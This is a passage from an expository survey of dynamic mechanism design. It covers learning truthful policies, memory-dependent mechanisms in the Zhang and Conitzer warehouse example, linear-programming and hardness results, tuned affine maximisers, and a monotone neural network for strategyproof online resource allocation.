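The planner keeps each policy for a stretch of rounds, and the stretches grow longer. At the start of each stretch, it charges nothing until the effects of the previous policy have faded. To learn about policies it never runs, it uses only policies that take every action in every state with at least a small frequency δ. This restriction lowers welfare, and Leon and Etesami choose δ so that the loss is at most ε per agent per round.

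With ε fixed, the average welfare loss doesn't go to zero. Leon and Etesami state that a planner who knows T can choose ε of order T^(−1/3) and get regret of order T^(2/3). But their bound also contains the factor δ^(−1/3), and δ has to shrink with ε. If the two shrink in proportion, the best ε is of order T^(−1/4), and the bound becomes order T^(3/4).

An honest agent's long-run average payoff is at least zero whatever the others do. The average gain from lying goes to zero, but only if the other agents' reports follow a fixed distribution for each state and action. This condition covers honest agents and consistent liars, but not agents who adjust their reports based on what they have seen.

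### Is a small gain from lying small enough?

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins object to approximate guarantees of truthfulness because an agent may have to lie a lot to make a small gain. Also, if honesty isn't exactly an equilibrium, agents may expect others to lie, which gives them more reason to lie. They accept such guarantees where agents would lie only for a significant gain. The size of the possible gain depends on the setting. In *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026), the planner calculates payments only from an exploration phase that ignores the bids, and the average gain from lying is of order T^(−1/4) per round. For a million rounds, T^(−1/4) is about 0.03, while T^(−1/3) is 0.01. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) also separates exploration from exploitation and proves approximate truthfulness for agents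 who only compare pairs of outcomes.

Exact truthfulness is possible in some other learning problems. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) studies a planner who consults one forecaster per round and later sees the outcome. Forecasters want to be chosen as often as possible, and honesty is exactly optimal for them over the whole sequence of rounds. With separate exploration, regret is again of order T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor.

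Agents who don't plan ahead are easier to learn from. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) considers a planner who pays people to label images but doesn't know the correct labels, and so has to compare the labellers' reports with one another. The payments that make honesty best depend on how the labellers' observations are related, which the planner has to learn. The planner starts with payments generous enough to keep labellers honest under every relationship consistent with the data, and reduces them as its estimates improve. With high probability, honesty is best for each labeller in every round, provided the others are honest, and the planner overspends by an amount of order √T over T rounds, which is the lowest possible order. The labellers care only about their pay in the current round, so none of them would give a false label to change later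 payments.

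## How are the best truthful policies found, and what do they look like?

The mechanisms in the earlier sections came from proofs, and most of them aim at social welfare. A planner with a different aim can have a computer search for the best truthful policy. The search is much harder than solving an ordinary MDP, partly because a truthful policy may have to depend on the past.

When the planner can see the state, an MDP always has an optimal policy that is *memoryless*, meaning it depends only on the current state and the time. The state contains everything that affects later rewards, so two histories that end in the same state leave the planner with the same problem. This reasoning fails when the planner has to ask an agent for the state. The agent's report depends on what it expects the planner to do later, so the planner may want to act differently in the same state depending on earlier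 reports.

### Ten warehouses

Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, study one agent who privately sees the state in every period and a planner who takes the actions and has its own rewards. They prove that the best memoryless truthful mechanism can be arbitrarily worse than the best truthful mechanism.

In their example, with a story added, Ben owns ten warehouses, and only he knows which one has faulty wiring. Tomorrow the planner will inspect one warehouse. The planner gains 1 if it picks the faulty one, and Ben gains 1 if it picks any other.

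If the planner asks Ben tomorrow, the answer is useless. Ben will name the faulty warehouse only if doing so doesn't make an inspection there more likely than any other answer would, so the planner finds the fault one time in ten, or one time in n with n warehouses. Charging for answers doesn't help, because keeping Ben honest would require naming warehouse 1 to cost at least 1 less than naming warehouse 2 and vice versa, which is impossible.

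Now suppose Ben cares only about his reward in the current period. His answer doesn't affect today's reward, so he has no reason to lie if the planner asks him today. The planner remembers his answer, inspects the warehouse he named tomorrow, and always finds the fault.

If Ben looked ahead, he would lie today as well. Zhang and Conitzer claim the same gap for patient agents, but the mechanism in their proof isn't truthful, because an honest agent gets at most 1 and a liar can get 2. The claim does hold in a different example. Suppose the inspection takes place today, and tomorrow the planner can send a free repair crew to one warehouse. The crew is worth 2 to Ben if it goes to the faulty warehouse and nothing otherwise, and the planner doesn't mind where it goes. The planner inspects the warehouse that Ben names and sends the crew to the same place. Ben gets 0 today and 2 tomorrow if he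 is honest, and 1 today and 0 tomorrow if he lies.

A memoryless planner can't link the two decisions. Ben could lie today, tell the truth tomorrow and still get his repair, so the planner is back to finding the fault one time in ten.

If the repair is worth only 0.5 to Ben, the threat of losing it isn't enough to make him accept an inspection that is sure to happen. The best truthful policy then inspects the warehouse he names with probability 0.55 and each of the others with probability 0.05. If Ben is honest, he expects 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. If he lies, the planner inspects the faulty warehouse with probability 0.05, so Ben also expects 0.95. This policy uses both memory and chance, although an ordinary MDP requires neither.

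The dynamic pivot mechanism needs only the current state and current reports. Each period's charge covers the expected harm to the other agents in later periods, so the planner has no promises or debts to carry forward. This works because the planner's goal is social welfare, for which suitable charges always exist. A revenue-seeking planner may need memory even with payments, as the handicaps in the bandit auctions showed. A planner without payments can use promised future returns.

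### A linear program over histories

Zhang and Conitzer compute the best mechanism with a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The usual linear program for an MDP has one variable for each action in each state and period, and together these variables form the occupancy measure. Their program has one for each action in each state after each history. If reports are honest, x(h, s, a) is the probability that the process goes through history h and reaches state s, and the planner then takes action a. The planner's return is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the matching reward, plus any payments it collects.

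One group of constraints makes the probabilities consistent. The chance of reaching state s′ after h, s and a must equal x(h, s, a) times the transition probability. Another group makes the mechanism truthful. Write π(a | h, s) for the probability that the planner takes action a after history h and a report of s. Let v be the agent's reward and G(h, s) its expected return from then on if it is honest. Without payments, the constraint for an agent who is in state s and might claim s′ is

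G(h, s) ≥ Σ π(a | h, s′) × [v(s, a) + Σ P(s″ | s, a) × G(h′, s″)],

where the first sum runs over actions a, the second over next states s″, and h′ is the history h followed by s′ and a. The right-hand side is the agent's return if it claims s′ once and is honest afterwards. Its rewards and the next state depend on its true state, while the planner's actions depend on the claimed one. By the one-shot deviation principle, it is enough to rule out single lies.

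This constraint isn't linear because it multiplies π and G, which are both unknown. Zhang and Conitzer make it linear by multiplying every term by the probability of reaching the history and treating each product as a single variable.

An agent who lied yesterday may today be in a state that could never follow its false report. Honest agents never produce such a history, so it has probability zero, and without a correction the program would not constrain what the planner does after it. An agent could then profit from reaching it. Zhang and Conitzer give these transitions an artificial probability of 1 in the consistency constraints, so that the truthfulness constraints apply there too, but leave them out of the planner's and the agent's returns.

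The program can also forbid payments, limit their size, or guarantee that the agent never wants to leave. It finds an exactly optimal mechanism, but that mechanism may be randomized. Finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-hard even for one-time decisions.

The program is very large because there are so many histories. With two states, two actions and ten periods, the ordinary program for an MDP has 40 variables, while this one has about 1.4 million x variables alone. With twenty periods, it has more than a trillion. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions only if the number of periods is fixed.

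### Long horizons

Zhang and Conitzer prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the planner a fraction 7/8 + ε of the best truthful return when there are many periods, for any constant ε > 0.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a mechanism design problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true", and the aim is to set each variable to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. In the MDP, the state is a randomly drawn clause that only the agent sees. In period t, the planner declares variable t true or false. The first time a declaration satisfies the clause, the planner gains 1 and the agent loses 1.

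If the planner's declarations depended on the reports, the agent would choose the reports that led to the worst declarations for the planner. The planner therefore does best with a fixed list of declarations, and its expected return is the share of clauses that the list satisfies. Finding the best mechanism means finding the list that satisfies the most clauses. If each clause has three different variables, choosing values at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger constant share unless P = NP.

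In this construction the agent never helps the planner, so the planner in effect acts in an MDP without seeing the state, which was already known to be hard. The theorem doesn't show that problems with partly shared interests are equally hard. Zhang and Conitzer prove the same 7/8 barrier for memoryless mechanisms, so restricting the planner to such mechanisms doesn't make the computation easier.

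The problem becomes manageable if the planner learns the true state after each period. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, where the agent may also take actions. What can happen later then depends only on the last state and actions. For each combination of these, they work backwards from the last period to find which pairs of future returns, one for the planner and one for the agent, a truthful policy can deliver.

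While the policy runs, the planner remembers only the latest state and actions and one promised pair of returns. The agent's half of the pair plays the same role as the balance kept by Guo and Hörner's planner. For any ε, Gan and colleagues' algorithm finds a policy that is exactly truthful and within ε of the best one, in time polynomial in the size of the problem, the number of periods and 1/ε.

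If the planner also has to learn the transition probabilities, the planner's and the agent's regret are both of order T^(2/3) over T episodes, and truthfulness is only approximate. A tiny error in the estimated probabilities can abruptly change which policies are exactly truthful, so Gan and colleagues allow policies under which lying gains the agent very little.

Memory is also useful when agents act instead of reporting. In *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024), a planner pays an agent to act in an MDP. If several routes lead to the same state, the planner needs memory to refuse payment to an agent who took the wrong one. The best memoryless policy is NP-hard to approximate beyond some constant factor, but a polynomial-time algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with memory.

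### Short-sighted agents

The agent in a mechanism may be a succession of people who each stay for one period, such as researchers in a group with high turnover. Zhang and Conitzer show that against a short-sighted agent, the planner can choose the best action using only the time, the previous state and action, and the current report.

If two histories end with the same state and action, the probability of each current state is the same after both, and so are the planner's future opportunities. If the planner does better after one history, it can use that continuation after both. This doesn't change earlier agents' incentives, because they don't care about later periods. Patient agents would care, so the planner couldn't make this replacement.

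The planner can therefore work backwards from the last period. For each period and each possible previous state and action, it solves a one-time mechanism design problem in which its own rewards include the value of later periods. With two states, two actions and ten periods, it solves at most 40 small problems, and this number grows in proportion to the number of periods.

*Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) uses the same method for a planner who fills positions from a sequence of short-lived agents and can check only some of them. Each agent's incentives depend only on the state in which they report, but each decision changes how many positions and checks remain. Every optimal mechanism in this setting applies a threshold in each state.

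### How much the planner gains in random problems

Zhang and Conitzer tested their algorithms on randomly generated problems without payments. They drew the planner's reward for each state, action and period uniformly between 0 and 1, and varied how closely the agent's rewards matched the planner's. They compared the best truthful mechanism with a naive policy, which is optimal if the agent always tells the truth. Each figure below is an average over ten runs, given as a percentage of what the planner would get from an agent that always reported honestly.

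| Problem | Agent's interests | Naive policy | Best truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 actions, varying length | opposite | about 75% | about 95% |
| 2 states, 2 actions, varying length | unrelated | about 85% | about 95% |
| Largest numbers of states and actions, 2 periods | opposite | below 20% | about 70% |
| Largest numbers of states and actions, 2 periods | unrelated | about 50% | at least about 70% |

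Naive policies lose more as the problems grow, while longer horizons reduce the truthful mechanism's return only slightly. When a patient agent's interests are opposite to the planner's, the best mechanism ignores the agent's reports, as in the hardness proof. The planner still reaches 95 per cent in the small problems, so knowing the state adds little there. The experiments don't include memoryless truthful mechanisms, so they don't measure how much memory helps.

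Against an agent with opposite interests, the planner did noticeably better if the agent was short-sighted. This advantage disappeared when the correlation parameter, which runs from −1 for opposite interests to 1 for identical ones, reached about −0.25. Above that, the planner did slightly better with patient agents. A short-sighted agent could hurt a naive planner even when their rewards were identical, because it gave up larger later rewards for a small immediate one. The best mechanism for short-sighted agents recovered almost all of this loss.

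### Tuning weights and boosts

With several agents and unrestricted reward functions, searching through every truthful mechanism is infeasible, so Curry and colleagues search only among affine maximisers, which pick the policy with the highest weighted sum of the agents' returns plus boosts. These mechanisms are strategyproof whatever the weights and boosts. Agents report their whole reward functions once, before the first action.

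The planner knows the distribution of the agents' rewards and wants the weights and boosts that do best on average. Evaluating one choice of weights and boosts requires solving an MDP for every sampled set of reports. A small change in a boost usually leaves the best policy unchanged but occasionally switches it, so the result for a single set of reports changes in jumps, and its slope can't guide the search. Curry and colleagues prove that, for objectives such as revenue, the average result over all possible reports is smooth almost everywhere. They estimate the slope of this average either from random changes to the weights and boosts or by adding a small term that makes the best policy change gradually. They remove that term before the final evaluation so that the mechanism is exactly strategyproof.

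In the first experiment, a seller offers identical items one after another to bidders who each want one item and whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The baseline is the pivot mechanism.

| Bidders | Items | Revenue, pivot mechanism | Revenue, best tuned mechanism | Highest possible revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.678 | 0.719 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.601 | 0.910 | 0.988 |
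| 5 | 3 | 0.999 | 1.074 | 1.203 |

The gain is largest when items are plentiful, because bidders then cause each other little loss and pivot payments are low. The tuned boosts work like a minimum price and sometimes leave an item unsold.

The last column follows from the reduced values in an earlier section. A revenue-maximising seller serves the highest bidders with values above one half. An affine maximiser does exactly this if every sale carries a boost of −0.5, so restricting the search to affine maximisers loses no revenue here. The remaining gap comes from the search, which can stop at settings that no small change improves. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, notes that automated design does not guarantee optimality.

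In the second experiment, workers report how long each task would take them, tasks arrive one at a time, and the planner wants the last worker to finish as early as possible. The pivot mechanism minimises total work instead, which may leave one fast worker with most of the tasks. On average, tuning shortened the finishing time by 2 to 13 per cent when all workers' times came from the same distribution, and by 7 to 17 per cent when they came from different ones. For the one-time version with n workers, the survey reports a 2023 proof that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time less than n times the shortest possible. The pivot mechanism already achieves this bound, so tuning can't improve the worst-case guarantee.

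In the third, the planner moves around a grid and each agent gets a reward when the planner reaches a particular square. Tuning raised revenue by at least 10 per cent in every setting. The boosts favoured staying near the starting square, so agents had to report higher rewards to draw the planner away.

The slope-based searches usually beat a search through 10,000 sampled settings, and took at most about four hours, compared with up to 32. All the problems were small, with at most five agents in the auctions.

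The search covers only affine maximisers, so it leaves out other truthful rules, such as Mishra and colleagues' rules with weights that differ between periods. How much this restriction worsens the result depends on the problem. The auctions favour affine maximisers because the bidders' values are uniformly distributed, which makes a bidder's reduced value a linear function of its value. When values follow non-uniform distributions that differ between bidders, the revenue-maximising rule usually isn't an affine maximiser.

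### Learning which offers to make

Another way to guarantee truthfulness is to restrict how the planner interacts with the agents. In *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms* (2020), Brero, Eden and colleagues let the planner approach agents one at a time and offer items at fixed prices. An agent can't change the prices it faces, so it does best to take what it wants most. The researchers use reinforcement learning to choose which agent to approach next and what prices to offer, based on what earlier agents bought. Here the MDP describes the selling process itself, and the agents' values are its hidden part. In several experiments, the researchers found optimal or nearly optimal mechanisms within this class. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), adapting the offers to earlier purchases can be necessary for the highest welfare even in simple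 cases.

### A neural network that has to be monotone

*Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (Dehghan, Stein and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider with several kinds of resources, such as processors or charging points. One task arrives in each period. Its owner reports the task's value, its duration and how much of each resource it needs, and the provider immediately and permanently accepts or rejects it. The provider wants to maximise welfare, so it must weigh each task against the more valuable ones it may displace.

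As in Jane's auction, a monotone rule is strategyproof if each accepted owner pays the critical price, the lowest value that would still have won. A neural network trained only for welfare needn't be monotone. Dehghan and colleagues searched for profitable lies against an unconstrained network and, in the worst of its trained versions, found them in 43 per cent of the situations they checked. A network constrained only in the reported value still allowed them in 29 per cent.

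Their own network estimates how much future welfare the provider gains by accepting a task instead of rejecting it. The weights on the owner's report keep the right signs throughout training, so a higher value can only raise the estimate, and a longer duration or larger demand can only lower it. The weights on the time and resource availability are unrestricted because owners don't report these.

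There is no formula for the critical price in a network of this kind, so the provider searches for it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Rounding errors could give a longer task a slightly lower price than a shorter one, which would let an owner gain by overstating the duration. To prevent this, the provider bounds every rounding error and adds a tiny surcharge that rises with duration and demand.

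The main comparison is with another strategyproof linear rule, published by Stein and others in 2020. It gives each busy resource a single weight for all tasks. Dehghan and colleagues built an example that this rule can't handle. Low-value task C needs resource 1, and valuable task A needs resources 1 and 2, so accepting C can block A only while resource 2 is free. Likewise, low-value task D needs resource 4, and valuable task B needs resources 3 and 4.

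The provider should accept C and reject D when resource 2 is busy and resource 3 is free, and do the opposite when resource 2 is free and resource 3 is busy. The linear rule cannot make both choices, because it adds the same amount to both tasks' scores for a busy resource. If C scores higher than D in one case, it also does in the other.

Dehghan and colleagues measured welfare as a share of an upper bound calculated with full knowledge of future arrivals:

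| Rule | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 89.0% |
| Linear rule | 93.8% |
| Monotone network, trained by reinforcement learning | 97.8% |
| Monotone network, trained by imitation | 97.5% |

Training the network by reinforcement learning took about six and a half hours, while training it to imitate a hand-written rule took 261 seconds. The rule doesn't need to be strategyproof, because the network's structure and the payments guarantee strategyproofness.

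The network's advantage is specific to this case. On two of the four other streams of tasks, different monotone networks did better, with 94.6 per cent against 91.2 on one and 82.4 against 81.2 on the other. On the remaining two streams, the linear rule reached 99.2 and 95.9 per cent. The upper bound assumes that the provider knows the future, so the remaining gaps don't measure the welfare lost to monotonicity alone.

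Truthfulness also doesn't ensure that owners benefit much. On the stream with the two pairs, revenue from the network's critical prices was more than 94 per cent of the welfare, compared with about a third for the linear rule. All tasks of a type have the same value in that stream, so a learned threshold can lie just below that value.

The guarantee assumes that the provider sees when each task arrives, so an owner can't gain by waiting, as the buyer in Jane's ice cream auction did. It also assumes that an owner gets nothing from partial service and that each owner deals with the provider only once. Dehghan and colleagues leave repeated reports and false arrival times to future work.
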